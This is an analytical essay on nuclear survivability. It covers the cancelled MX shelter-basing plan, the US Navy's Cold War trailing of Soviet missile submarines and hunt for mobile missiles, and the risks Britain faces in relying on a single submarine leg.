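Soule and Davison warned that Soviet agents might plant sensors near the shelters or along the roads, and that future satellites might follow the transporters or detect a signature from space. They wrote that the threat of detection "is not, and can never be, completely eliminated". If the Soviet Union did find a method, the United States might have little or no warning of it before a war. Each new kind of sensor might also require another countermeasure.

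They considered planted sensors especially worrying if the Air Force fenced off only a small area around each shelter. The Department of Defense chose to do this, planning to enclose two and a half acres at each site and leave the rest of the land open for grazing, mining and recreation, with radar towers to watch for intruders. This made the plan easier for local people to accept, but it let strangers come much closer to the missiles.

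The Pentagon was more confident than the Congressional Budget Office. It acknowledged that survival "hinges on keeping missile location uncertain" and called this the principal technical problem, but it expected decoys and the reshuffling of missiles to prevent any credible threat to the secrecy of their locations "in the foreseeable future". This forecast could cover only the sensors that the Pentagon's engineers had considered, a limitation similar to that of the auditors' later assurance about submarines.

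The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* reported in June 1981 that the Office of Technology Assessment had found five ways of basing the MX that seemed feasible, including the shelter plan. The office judged that each had serious risks, high cost, important uncertainties or significant drawbacks, and it doubted that any would make the MX survivable much before 1990.

The published costs also depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret. In their main case, Soule and Davison supposed that the Soviet Union could attack a system of 5,500 shelters and 310 missiles with 4,440 warheads. The attack would destroy about 3,700 shelters and leave 100 missiles, with only a 10 percent chance that fewer than 80 would survive. These estimates assumed that the Soviet Union could not tell which shelters were occupied. The 10 percent covered bad luck in the attack but not the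 chance of a detection breakthrough.

### How many missiles survive if the secret leaks

To see what a breakthrough could do to the 4,600-shelter plan, suppose an attacker has 2,300 warheads, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying the shelter it hits. If the attacker knows nothing about where the missiles are, it can fire one warhead at each of 2,300 shelters, half the total. Each missile then has a 50 percent chance of being in a targeted shelter and a 45 percent chance of being destroyed. On average, 110 of the 200 missiles survive.

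Suppose a new sensor rules out half of the 4,400 empty shelters. The attacker still doesn't know where any given missile is, but only 2,400 shelters remain, and its 2,300 warheads can target nearly all of them. The number of surviving missiles is 200 × (1 − 0.9 × 2,300/2,400), or about 28. Without the sensor, the attacker would have needed about 4,400 warheads to do as much damage.

The plan's layout would make matters worse, because each group of 23 shelters held one missile. Soule and Davison pointed out that finding the missile also reveals that the other 22 shelters are empty. The attacker can then fire two warheads at the missile, skip the empty shelters and use the saved warheads elsewhere.

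| What the attacker knows | Warheads used | Missiles that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,300 | 110 |
| Where 20 of the missiles are | 2,300 | 92 |
| Which shelters make up half of the empty ones | 2,300 | 28 |
| Where 100 of the missiles are | 2,300 | 19 |
| Where all 200 missiles are | 200 | 20 |
| Where all 200 missiles are | 400 | 2 |

The last row and the rows in which the attacker finds only some of the missiles assume that the second warhead's chance of missing is independent of the first's. A small leak does limited harm. If the attacker learns where 20 missiles are, 18 fewer survive. But an attacker that finds half the missiles can destroy about nine-tenths of the force.

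The Pentagon wanted a Soviet attack to use up more warheads than it destroyed. The plan would easily achieve this as long as the missiles' locations stayed secret. Each MX carried ten warheads, so an attacker that used 2,300 warheads to destroy 90 missiles would eliminate only 900. An attacker that knew where every missile was could eliminate 1,800 warheads with 200, a very favorable exchange if one considered only the land-based leg.

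The failure of the decoys would not by itself make a disarming strike safe, because submarines, bombers and even two surviving MX missiles could still retaliate. But it would remove most of the land-based missiles' value as a backup for the submarines and bombers.

### One secret behind thousands of decoys

An attacker that did not know which shelters held missiles would need at least 4,600 warheads to hit all 200, or 23 times as many warheads as there were missiles. But the protection provided by the 4,400 empty shelters all depends on keeping the missiles' locations secret, so one unforeseen signature could expose every missile at once.

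Suppose ageing rocket fuel gives off a gas that nobody has measured, and some of it escapes from the shelter. The simulators contain chemicals that imitate the known traces of fuel, but not this one. A sensor for the gas would identify the 200 real missiles, however many simulators of that design the Air Force built.

Making the simulators in several designs would help if the Soviet Union learned to recognise one of them. With four designs in equal numbers, it could rule out only a quarter of the empty shelters, and about 82 missiles would survive an attack with 2,300 warheads. But if the telltale feature belonged to the missile, as with the gas, all four designs would probably lack it, and the variety would not help. The same difficulty would affect any field of identical silos in which only some hold missiles, as may be true of China's newer fields.

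The regular layout would also help an attacker check a new sensor. The Pentagon had published that each group held one missile. If a sensor picked out exactly one shelter in each of the 200 groups, its operators could be fairly sure that it was detecting missiles rather than random variations in the soil. Wohlstetter's argument that doubt deters an attacker would then be much weaker. The glossary lists a variant in which missiles could have moved among all the shelters in a valley. With less regular numbers of missiles, both this check and the elimination of empty neighbours would have been harder.

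The Department of Defense wanted no two legs of the triad to share a vulnerability, and it rated the shelter plan highly on this point. That was reasonable for known sensors, since a device that detects submarines by sound would not find a missile in the desert. But the plan would have made the land-based leg depend mainly on concealment, as submarines do, so the triad would have become less diverse in that respect.

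### Reshuffling, repairs and more shelters

Defenders of the plan had several answers to the danger of a leak. The quickest was to move the missiles. If the Air Force had reason to think the Soviet Union knew their locations, the transporters would immediately begin a new series of real and pretended exchanges. The Pentagon preferred horizontal shelters to vertical ones partly because crews could make these exchanges much faster.

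Reshuffling works well against a leak of past locations. If a spy steals the list of occupied shelters, the list becomes worthless once the missiles have moved, and the expected number of survivors returns to 110. Reshuffling can also defeat a slow sensor. In the Office of Technology Assessment's glossary, "intelligence cycle time" is the interval between sighting a target and delivering weapons against it. If Soviet agents needed several weeks to survey the shelters and the missiles moved every few days, much of the survey would be out of date before anyone could use it.

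Reshuffling the missiles achieves little against a sensor that can quickly find them wherever they go, except perhaps during the move itself. The Air Force also has to know that their locations have been exposed before it can respond by reshuffling them. The operating plan left missiles in place for months, partly because frequent moves would be expensive, so an undetected leak could remain useful to an attacker for a long time.

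Soule and Davison reported that the Air Force also envisaged a permanent programme to investigate new methods of detection and find ways to defeat them, similar to one the Navy already ran for its submarines. If American scientists discovered the leaking gas first, they could add it to the simulators or seal the missile's canister. Such a programme can reveal an unforeseen weakness before a rival exploits it, but it fails if the rival's scientists find the weakness first and keep it secret.

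The Pentagon's third answer was to build more shelters, which it said it could do faster and more cheaply than the Soviet Union could add warheads. This addressed the threat of a larger Soviet arsenal, and Soule and Davison's estimates suggest that it would have worked, though at greater cost. Their main case assumed a total of 5,928 Soviet warheads and cost about $35 billion. Protecting the same number of American warheads would cost about $48 billion against 15,000 Soviet warheads and about $63 billion against 23,000.

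Building more shelters would be a less effective response to better sensors. If a sensor could rule out half of the empty shelters, the United States would need about 9,000 shelters to restore the 110 surviving missiles in the earlier example. At Soule and Davison's prices, the extra 4,400 would cost up to $11 billion, and construction would take years. If a sensor could find every missile, adding empty shelters would not protect them.

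Missile defence, the remaining option, had the same limitation. The Pentagon explained that interceptors could protect only the occupied shelters and ignore warheads heading for empty ones. With 200 reliable interceptors, one for each missile, an attacker that did not know where the missiles were would have to fire two warheads at every shelter, which would raise the number needed from 4,600 to 9,200. An attacker that knew the locations would need only 200 more, or 400 in total. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences also prohibited such a system.

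Soule and Davison described a version of the plan that depended less on secrecy. Trains would carry the missiles between shelters along covered trenches, and might be able to move them quickly after sensors detected a Soviet launch. The missiles might then escape even if the Soviet Union had known their positions beforehand. This second way to survive would depend on warning, and the trench system would cost about $36 billion, compared with about $30 billion for a similar number of missiles in vertical shelters.

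### Why the plan was dropped

The technical case against the plan concerned the number of Soviet warheads more than new sensors. The shelters would protect the missiles only if there were more shelters than the Soviet Union could destroy, and the proposed SALT II arms treaty would have limited Soviet warheads. But in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The General Accounting Office warned that without such limits the missiles' survival might require a larger shelter system, missile defences, or both. It also doubted that the Air Force could meet its cost goals or deploy the first missiles in July 1986.

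Arms control also created a difficulty, because the United States had to hide its missiles while letting the Soviet Union count them. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes viewing ports in the shelter roofs, meant to let satellites count the missiles. A satellite that could see into all 23 shelters in a group would also see which one held the missile, so crews would have to reshuffle after each count. The two governments also disagreed about what to count. According to *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Soviet officials regarded each shelter as a fixed launcher, and SALT II would have banned new fixed launchers. American officials replied that a shelter could not launch anything without the separate equipment that travelled with the missile.

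The political objections were about land, money and disruption. Construction would have taken more than eight years and employed about 17,000 workers at its peak, in thinly populated country. The U.S. Senate held hearings in May 1980 at the request of Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah, whose states would have held many of the shelters. Medalia (1981) wrote in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, for the Congressional Research Service, that Reagan had apparently opposed the plan in his campaign because of its social and environmental effects, cost and complexity. These reasons did not include a newly discovered signature. Reagan's administration set up a panel in March 1981 to review the alternatives, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*.

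By September the Air Force and the armed services committees in Congress still strongly supported the shelters, but Reagan seemed unwilling to build all 4,600. Medalia reported that the leading alternative was to put 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. This would have eased the political problem but given up most of the protection. Even without a new sensor, the attacker in the earlier example could fire at least two warheads at every shelter and leave fewer than one missile on average. Soule and Davison had warned in 1979 that Congress could not sensibly buy only part of the system. In their main case, the first 2,500 shelters would save only about 150 warheads.

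Reagan rejected the shelter plan in October 1981. Zwart (2012) recounts that the programme, which was meant to put 200 missiles in survivable bases, ended with 50 missiles in existing silos. The Air Force never built the shelters, so Soviet scientists could not test their sensors against the finished decoys. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the concealment would have failed, and the Pentagon's confidence in it was never tested.

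## Soviet forces under secret American tracking

The US Navy began following Soviet missile submarines in the late 1960s, using methods it kept secret, and was still following them while American officials were planning to hide missiles in the desert. In the 1980s American intelligence agencies also set out to find Soviet mobile missiles on land. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) collects the declassified evidence and argues that most analysts had badly underrated both efforts. The Navy's tracking is probably the closest real case of a detection breakthrough against a nuclear force, although it came from years of engineering rather than a single discovery.

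### Following submarines by sound

The tracking relied on a network of microphones fixed to the seabed, called the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS. Sound slows as seawater gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so low-frequency noise can stay trapped there and travel for hundreds of miles. Shore stations analysed the recordings to estimate a submarine's position. An aircraft with floating microphones, or an attack submarine (one built to hunt other vessels), would then locate it more precisely.

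Geography helped the Americans track Soviet missile submarines. The missiles on the Soviet "Yankee" class, which began patrols in the late 1960s, could not reach the United States from Soviet waters. To get within range in the Atlantic, a Yankee had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans were listening. Owen Coté's *The Third Battle* (2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes how an attack submarine would follow behind the Yankee, where the Soviet crew's sonar was least sensitive, and could sometimes stay there for the whole patrol.

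Soviet boats were loud largely because Soviet designers gave noise less attention. American designers tested their own submarines against SOSUS, which often picked up noises they had missed. Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the Navy, said in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the American methods and that he expected Soviet engineers to adopt them. The Navy kept predicting this for years. As late as 1976, its experts wrongly forecast that the newest Soviet missile submarines would be much quieter.

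The Navy took care not to reveal its advantage. Crews following up a SOSUS contact on a Soviet submarine only listened, because active sonar sends out pulses that the target can hear. They often trained against diesel trawlers, which sound like a diesel submarine running its engines just below the surface.

### How completely the Navy could follow them

The best-documented trail took place in 1978. Polmar and Moore, in *Cold War Strategic ASW*, recount that the attack submarine USS Batfish intercepted a Yankee in the Norwegian Sea on 17 March, after satellites and Norwegian intelligence indicated that it was probably leaving port. Batfish lost it in a storm two days later, and a patrol aircraft searched for it. After regaining firm contact, Batfish followed it for 44 days without a break, including 19 days when the Soviet boat was on alert. The Soviet crew made this easier by using active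 sonar every few hours and manoeuvring on a rigid timetable. Batfish's commander later said that Soviet crews would certainly have changed these habits in a war.

This was the longest trail of a Yankee until then, so it does not show what the Navy usually managed. But trailing was certainly common. Long and Green cite at least three collisions in 1970 alone between American submarines and Soviet ones they were following. They also quote Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s. He recalled that his staff could identify Soviet missile submarines by hull number and "do a body count", in port or at sea, and that American attack submarines were following those at sea.

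Polmar and Moore, however, report that some Soviet missile submarines reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected and that trails sometimes failed. In October 1986 USS Augusta, while trailing one Soviet submarine, reportedly collided with a missile submarine it had not detected. Jeremiah was describing one ocean from memory, and most of the intelligence behind his claim is still secret. The public record does not show what share of Soviet patrols the Navy followed from start to finish.

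However, the Navy only had to find the submarines that were at sea. Coté estimates that in peacetime 80 to 90 percent of about 65 Soviet missile submarines were in port at any time, which left between 7 and 13 at sea. A surprise nuclear attack could destroy those in port, because their bases were known.

### What Moscow learned from John Walker

The Soviet Union had a spy in the US Navy from about the time the Yankee patrols began. In October 1967 John Walker, a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington with a list of settings for a cipher machine and offered to sell more. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that he gave the KGB settings for a second type of machine early in January 1968. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship carrying a machine of that type. Walker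 recruited a Navy friend, Jerry Whitworth, who was spying by the summer of 1975, and later his brother and son. The ring operated until the FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after his former wife reported him.

According to Polmar and Moore, Walker's position gave him access to details of American submarine operations, war plans and SOSUS. Coté writes that the spy ring's information showed Moscow how vulnerable its missile submarines were. Changes in Soviet naval behaviour had puzzled American analysts since the 1970s, until Walker's arrest explained them.

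It is less clear when Soviet leaders understood the problem. Walker claimed that he had supplied mostly out-of-date cipher settings, although his account may be self-serving. The Soviet Navy had other reasons for suspicion, such as the collisions. By the mid-1970s it had moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the Yankees on patrol there. Soviet leaders may therefore have been unaware of the problem for only a few months, and probably for no more than about seven years.

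That is much shorter than the life of a submarine, but Moscow learned part of what it knew by luck. Walker had volunteered to spy, and American investigators did not suspect him for most of the 18 years he did so. A state without such a source might rely on an exposed force for much longer.

### Longer range, home waters and quieter boats

The first remedy was a longer-range missile. In 1972 the first Delta-class submarine went to sea with a missile that could travel about 4,200 nautical miles. The missile could reach nearly all of the United States from Arctic waters or the Sea of Okhotsk, so the submarine did not need to pass the American microphones. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 42 Deltas.

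Walker's reports probably did not prompt this change. A new submarine and missile take years to design, so Soviet engineers had almost certainly started before his information could have had much effect. Longer range also suited the Soviet practice of keeping most submarines in port, ready to leave in a crisis, and made communication with them easier.

During the 1970s the Soviet Navy also began to concentrate on defending the Deltas' patrol areas, which Western analysts called bastions. Its worldwide exercise in 1975 emphasised operations in distant waters and attacks on Western shipping, but later exercises focused on hunting enemy submarines and protecting missile submarines. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, report that by 1982 American intelligence expected the protection of home waters to occupy nearly all of the Northern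 and Pacific fleets in a war, along with perhaps two-thirds of the Soviet attack submarines.

The Americans pursued the Deltas in those waters. SOSUS was much less useful there because the sea was too shallow for sound to travel in the deep layer. Instead, the Navy could station attack submarines near Soviet ports to follow missile submarines as they came out. It also used ships that towed long strings of microphones, and it had sensors it could drop quickly onto the seabed. In July 1980 naval intelligence began a daily report on missile submarines in Soviet home waters.

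Nobody knows how well this tracking would have worked in a war. Coté notes that almost every unclassified assessment was pessimistic, yet Soviet commanders behaved as though the threat was serious. Their behaviour is only weak evidence that it was, because American commanders were trying to frighten them. At least three times in the 1980s, the US Navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly as a demonstration.

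The Soviet Union also built quieter boats, but this took longest. The Victor III entered service in 1978, and the US Navy did not fully appreciate how quiet it was until 1981. The Akula, which could evade SOSUS, followed in the mid-1980s. Its designers had milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba that could shape quieter propellers. But the Victor III and the Akula were both attack submarines. Soviet missile submarines were still louder than the Akula, which gave the latest American boats a significant advantage over them. The quieting programme therefore helped the attack submarines more than the missile submarines they protected.

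| Date | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 to 1970 | Walker begins spying, and Yankee patrols start. | Attack submarines trail the Yankees. |
| 1972 to 1973 | The first Deltas enter service. | The microphone barriers lose much of their value. |
| Mid to late 1970s | The navy turns to defending home waters. | Batfish trails a Yankee for 44 days (1978). |
| 1978 to 1981 | The Victor III enters service (1978). | Daily reports on Soviet home waters begin (1980). |
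| Mid-1980s | The Akula and the SS-25 mobile missile enter service. | The FBI arrests Walker, and work on finding mobile missiles becomes urgent (1985). |

The Soviet Union therefore had a partial remedy within about five years of the first Yankee patrols. But a decade after those patrols began, the Navy was still trailing Yankees on patrol. The Soviet Union needed more than 15 years to build a submarine that could reliably escape long-range listening, and that submarine was not a missile submarine. A hedge against a detection breakthrough may have to last that long, even if the state learns of its weakness early.

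### Listening for missile trucks and trains

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried by a truck. It was also developing the SS-24, which would travel by rail. Moscow probably developed both mainly because accurate American missiles threatened its silos, but they also gave it a hidden force that did not depend on the sea.

In July of that year, President Reagan signed a directive ordering work "on an urgent basis" towards an ability to attack moving targets. According to a declassified National Security Agency (NSA) history that Long and Green cite, the United States was supposed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

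One way to find the missiles was through their crews' radio traffic. A missile truck travels with several other vehicles, which may carry a command post, fuel and guards, and the crews have to talk to each other and to headquarters. Satellites that pick up the same transmission from different positions can locate its source, but only to within several kilometres. If analysts can also read the messages, they may learn which launch site a code word refers to. Over months or years they could map the roads and sites the crews used.

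The other difficulty was striking the truck before it moved too far. By 1988 an Air Force analysis suggested that crews could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. If the missiles then took 30 minutes to arrive, a Soviet truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could have driven 28 kilometres from where the Americans located it. An attacker would have to bombard a large area or keep watching the truck until the warheads arrived. The Air Force was developing a stealthy high-altitude drone for continuous observation, but the government cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

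There is little evidence that the tracking succeeded. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of SS-24 trains in the 1980s. Matthew Aid, a historian of American intelligence, also reports interceptions of communications from the SS-24 and the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile. Long and Green infer that the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25. Censors have blacked out two pages of the NSA history that describe the agency's part in the work.

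By the late 1980s, American agencies were threatening two legs of the Soviet force at once by tracking submarines, mainly through sound, and mobile missiles, mainly through radio signals. Each leg required a separate programme. The Scowcroft Commission had wanted to make the Soviet Union divide its efforts in the same way, but the United States had enough money and determination to run both programmes.

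The programmes were not fully independent either. The NSA helped to track the submarines too, and American divers reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. An ability to read Soviet codes could therefore have exposed both legs. According to one source that Long and Green cite, American eavesdroppers also found a flaw that, until the Soviet Union fixed it, would have let the United States block orders to Soviet missile forces, submarines and aircraft. If that is true, a single weakness in command and control briefly threatened every leg.

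### What the other Soviet forces could still do

When the Yankees were most exposed, the Soviet Union relied mainly on missiles in silos for retaliation. Long and Green describe how these missiles became much harder to destroy in the 1960s. The Soviet Union built more silos, hardened them and later fitted many of the missiles with several warheads. Crews that had once needed hours to prepare a launch could do it within minutes in a crisis. A further programme followed in the 1970s, and Podvig (2008) writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that it made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable. In the same years, the US Navy was trailing Soviet submarines in the Atlantic.

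Seabed microphones did not weaken any of these defences. The estimate by Lieber and Press implies that even in 1985 a hardened silo would probably have survived a warhead from an American submarine. American land-based missiles were more dangerous to silos, but they took long enough to arrive that Soviet crews might have launched on warning. There is therefore good reason to think that in the late 1960s and 1970s the silos would have preserved the Soviet ability to retaliate even if the Americans had sunk every Soviet submarine.

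The case is weaker for the 1980s. Ford and Rosenberg write that the Navy could by then threaten the only forces Moscow might expect to survive an attack on its silos and bomber bases. They carried out their study for the directors of naval intelligence, and this judgement seems too strong. It leaves out silo missiles launched before the attack landed and, from 1985, the mobile missiles. The Soviet Union had also built a partly automatic launch system in case an attack killed its leaders. But all three legs were under greater threat than before, and more of the force depended on warning.

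Nobody attacked, so the other legs were never needed for retaliation, but that does not show that they deterred an attack. American leaders may have had no wish to start a nuclear war, or may have doubted that the tracking was good enough to rely on.

There is some evidence of doubt about the Navy's campaign. The target was to destroy only 50 to 75 percent of the force, so officials seem to have been planning to reduce the damage from retaliation rather than prevent it. A senior intelligence official told Polmar in 1997 that new sources in the late 1970s had shown there would be "more holes in our submarines than we originally thought", and that the Navy had to rewrite its war plan. Ford and Rosenberg add that some commentators doubted whether civilian leaders, fearing escalation, would have let the Navy begin the campaign.

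Other evidence points towards confidence. Jeremiah felt "very comfortable" that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the arms control talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance in its favour, which suggests that American leaders valued an advantage. But they could have valued it as a source of pressure without trusting it enough to attack. Long and Green leave open whether civilian leaders believed they had an advantage, or even understood the details.

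### From following submarines to destroying them

Many analysts had treated intelligence as an insuperable obstacle to an American strike. Long and Green argued that it was much better than those analysts believed, but took no position on whether a strike would have worked at any particular time. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected sceptics to object to how often the study relies on words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The objection is fair for mobile missiles, where much of the argument concerns what American agencies could have done, but weaker for submarines, because the Navy has released records of actual trails.

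Even a perfect record of trailing Soviet missile submarines would not have amounted to a disarming strike. Suppose ten of them are at sea, and American submarines have a 90 percent chance of following and sinking each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the probability of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent for each submarine, it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single Yankee-class submarine carried 16 missiles.

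An attack would also give the target some warning. In Coté's example, an American crew fires a torpedo from ten nautical miles away. The torpedo is so loud that the Soviet crew hears it almost at once, and they could fire back during the ten minutes or so it takes to arrive. According to Polmar and Moore, the Americans planned to sink a Yankee as it released its first missiles, or perhaps when they heard its missile tube covers opening. Sinking it then might have saved many cities, but probably not all of them.

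The Navy envisioned a slower campaign against the Deltas. Its submarines would hunt them for perhaps 30 to 60 days while the armies in Europe fought without nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would have had weeks to respond as they lost submarines one at a time, and critics feared that they might fire the missiles rather than lose them. Admiral William Small, who oversaw much of the planning as the Navy's second most senior officer, later said that nobody knew whether the strategy would be destabilising.

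Sceptics of the claims about mobile missiles often cite the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Long and Green reply that the Americans had not studied the Scud force in advance, that Iraqi crews avoided radio, and that the aircraft carried conventional weapons, which must land much closer to their target than a nuclear warhead does. The Scuds also weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, which made them easier to hide. These are good reasons not to treat the Scud hunt as proof that mobile missiles are safe, but they do not show that the United States could have destroyed the SS-25s. A nuclear force could also use radio less to avoid detection, though its leaders would then find it harder to control.

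The Soviet Union could have lost most of its submarines and many of its mobile missiles and still had a large force in silos. Long and Green point out that a state with a smaller arsenal would have much less left after such losses.

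## Britain, France and China: relying on one force, two or three

Britain, France and China have had to decide how many kinds of nuclear force to pay for with far fewer weapons than either superpower. Britain has had one leg since 1998 and France has had two since 1996. China has built three, mostly since the mid-2000s. The Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers publish widely used independent counts, gave these estimates in 2024 and 2025:

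| State | Warheads | For submarines | For other legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 225 | all | none |
| France | about 290 | about 240 | about 50, for aircraft |
| China | about 600 | about 72 | the rest, mostly for land-based missiles |

A method of finding submarines would therefore threaten all of Britain's warheads, more than four-fifths of France's and about an eighth of China's. These shares are rough, because submarines in port are already exposed and a breakthrough would newly endanger only those at sea.

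### One British submarine at sea

The Royal Air Force retired Britain's last air-dropped nuclear bomb, the WE.177, in 1998, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK to restore nuclear dyad with F-35A procurement*. Britain has since relied on Trident missiles aboard four Vanguard-class submarines, one of which is always on patrol, Janes notes. One submarine is usually out of service for a refit of about four years, so the other three take turns at sea.

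The UK Government explained this arrangement in *The Future of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Deterrent* (2006). Britain had one type of submarine, one type of missile and one warhead design. If it stopped continuous patrols, the whole force would at times be in one place, where it would be "unacceptably vulnerable". The government also argued that a force an enemy cannot attack can be small. At the time, it thought 48 warheads on the patrolling submarine were enough.

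The weakness of this arrangement is how few boats are at sea. Suppose a rival has a 50 percent chance of following and sinking any given submarine before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the rival has about a 0.1 percent chance of sinking all the submarines in a group of ten, compared with 25 percent for two and 50 percent for one. A tracking ability that would be almost useless against a large fleet could therefore be very dangerous to Britain.

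Britain could therefore lose its protection without a detection breakthrough. A skilled crew might find the patrolling submarine near its base and trail it, as USS Batfish trailed a Soviet boat for 44 days. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls even the American submarine leg brittle, because the loss of one boat removes all its missiles at once. If only one American boat were on alert, its loss could eliminate a leg of the triad. Britain has only the submarine leg, which it could lose with the patrolling boat unless a second happened to be at sea.

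### Why officials expected submarines to stay hidden

In 2006 British officials thought it "unlikely there will be any radical technological breakthrough" that would seriously reduce the submarine's advantage over its hunters. They accepted that unforeseen technologies might one day allow a rival to monitor submarines from the air, the sea or space. Even if that happened, they expected research and new tactics to keep the danger manageable, and they judged that submarines would still be the least vulnerable choice.

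The forecast about technology has the same limit as the American auditors' assurance in 1993. Confidence in countermeasures assumes that Britain would learn of the detection method in time and could respond quickly. Even with a spy's help, the Soviet Union needed more than 15 years to build a quiet enough submarine.

The claim that submarines are the least vulnerable choice is much stronger, but it is also narrower. Submarines may be the best single system, yet a country that has them may still need a second. The 2006 study compared submarines, aircraft, surface ships and silos as alternatives, which was reasonable for a government that expected to pay for only one. That comparison could not show how much safer a combination would be.

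The government also said it was confident that no hostile or potentially hostile state had detected a British missile submarine on patrol since the first one sailed in 1968. It may well have been right, but a crew cannot easily tell when a quieter submarine is following it, a problem Soviet crews faced in the late 1960s.

Officials returned to the subject in the Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013), which a coalition government had ordered to see whether Britain could do without a direct replacement for its submarines. The review looked ahead to 2060 and accepted that the ability to track submarines "may improve over time", but expected them to remain much harder to track than ships, silos or air bases. It too compared single systems.

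Ingram (2016), in *Will Trident still work in the future*, rejected the official view. He argued that submarines were certain to lose their place as the ideal platform, possibly sooner than many people believed. Ten years later, witnesses before the House of Commons Defence Committee still disagreed with him. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Commodore John Aitken, a former deputy director of submarines in the Royal Navy, described hunting Vanguard-class boats in exercises and finding them "disappointingly quiet". He explained that seawater forms layers that differ in temperature, saltiness and pressure, and that a crew that understands how sound passes through these layers can use them to hide.

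Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter told the same hearing that NASA had once made a small area of coastal water effectively transparent by combining several kinds of sensor, but he thought nobody could do this across an ocean. He said that finding a submarine in the North Atlantic would be impossible without excellent intelligence about where to start, and that the searcher might lose it again within an hour.

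This is good evidence about present methods but weaker evidence about the next forty years, because an exercise tests only the sensors that a navy already has. Roberts's condition also matters because British missile submarines leave from one base in western Scotland, so a rival already knows where to begin. It could not watch the whole Atlantic, but it might not need to. Brett Phaneuf, whose companies make underwater craft, told the committee that sensors and crewless vessels were becoming much cheaper and more common, though he did not expect them to make the ocean transparent either.

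### What a second British leg would cost

The 2006 study estimated that an aircraft system would cost more than twice as much as submarines over its life. It would need 20 large aircraft, 20 tankers to refuel them, a new cruise missile and a new warhead. Constant airborne patrols were impracticable, so the aircraft would usually wait on the ground, where a surprise attack could hit them.

Silos would cost about twice as much as submarines. The study considered 32 silos in two fields, but Britain has too little empty land to spread them out as the United States does. One American base in Wyoming has 150 silos across 12,600 square miles, almost a sixth of the area of Great Britain. If Britain packed its silos into an existing air base, one warhead might destroy them all. Firing the missiles on warning of an attack would not solve this problem, because a prime minister might have only a few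 minutes to decide. Officials rejected mobile launchers because Britain had no suitable missile and was too crowded to move one around safely.

By 2013 officials had found somewhat cheaper possibilities, including 36 F-35 fighters with supersonic cruise missiles. These fleets would normally stay at low readiness and could sustain high alert only for a limited period. The greatest difficulty was the warhead, because a design made for a ballistic missile would probably fail in a cruise missile, and vice versa. A ballistic missile warhead sits in a sheltered tube for years, then undergoes violent acceleration and a fall through the atmosphere, while a cruise missile warhead has to withstand handling, buffeting under an aircraft and a long flight through dense air.

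The review estimated that a new warhead for a cruise missile or bomb would take about 24 years and cost £8 billion to £10 billion, compared with £4 billion for a new Trident warhead. If work had begun in 2016, the first warheads would have been ready by about 2040. A national emergency programme might have saved five years, at high risk.

The Vanguard submarines could not safely last until 2040, so Britain would have had to build two new missile submarines to cover the years until then. Their cost made every alternative more expensive than replacing the submarine fleet. Britain might have owned two kinds of nuclear force for a time, but officials counted the two boats as a cost of changing systems rather than as part of a hedge.

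These figures weaken an argument made by critics of the American triad. Friedman and colleagues suggested that the United States could rely on submarines and restore another leg if intelligence showed that detection was improving. Britain would need roughly two decades' notice to do the same. A small nuclear power without a second warhead design can hardly wait for a warning, so it has to pay for a second leg in advance or accept the risk.

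Paying in advance for another leg is harder because the first is already expensive and leaves little money for a second. The Public Accounts Committee's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026) found that nuclear work takes up 18 to 25 percent of the defence budget. In 2006 the government expected running costs of 5 to 6 percent once the new submarines were in service, plus about 3 percent for buying them during the main years of spending. The newer figure probably covers more activities, so the comparison is loose.

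In practice, Britain's hedge against a detection breakthrough has been its allies. According to the 2013 review, some cheaper systems could deter a major nuclear power only alongside other nuclear states. A rival that sank the British submarine would still have to fear the United States and France. This hedge costs Britain little money. However, in 2006 the government's main argument for an independent force was that an enemy might doubt America's commitment to Europe, and the hedge is weakest in that situation.

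### American bombs on British aircraft

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's dual-capable aircraft mission (Hansard, *Nuclear-certified Aircraft Procurement*, 2025). In this mission, European air forces provide aircraft that can carry either conventional weapons or American nuclear bombs. Britain will own the aircraft but not the bombs, so the purchase will not give it an independent second nuclear force, although some commentators described it as the return of a British dyad.

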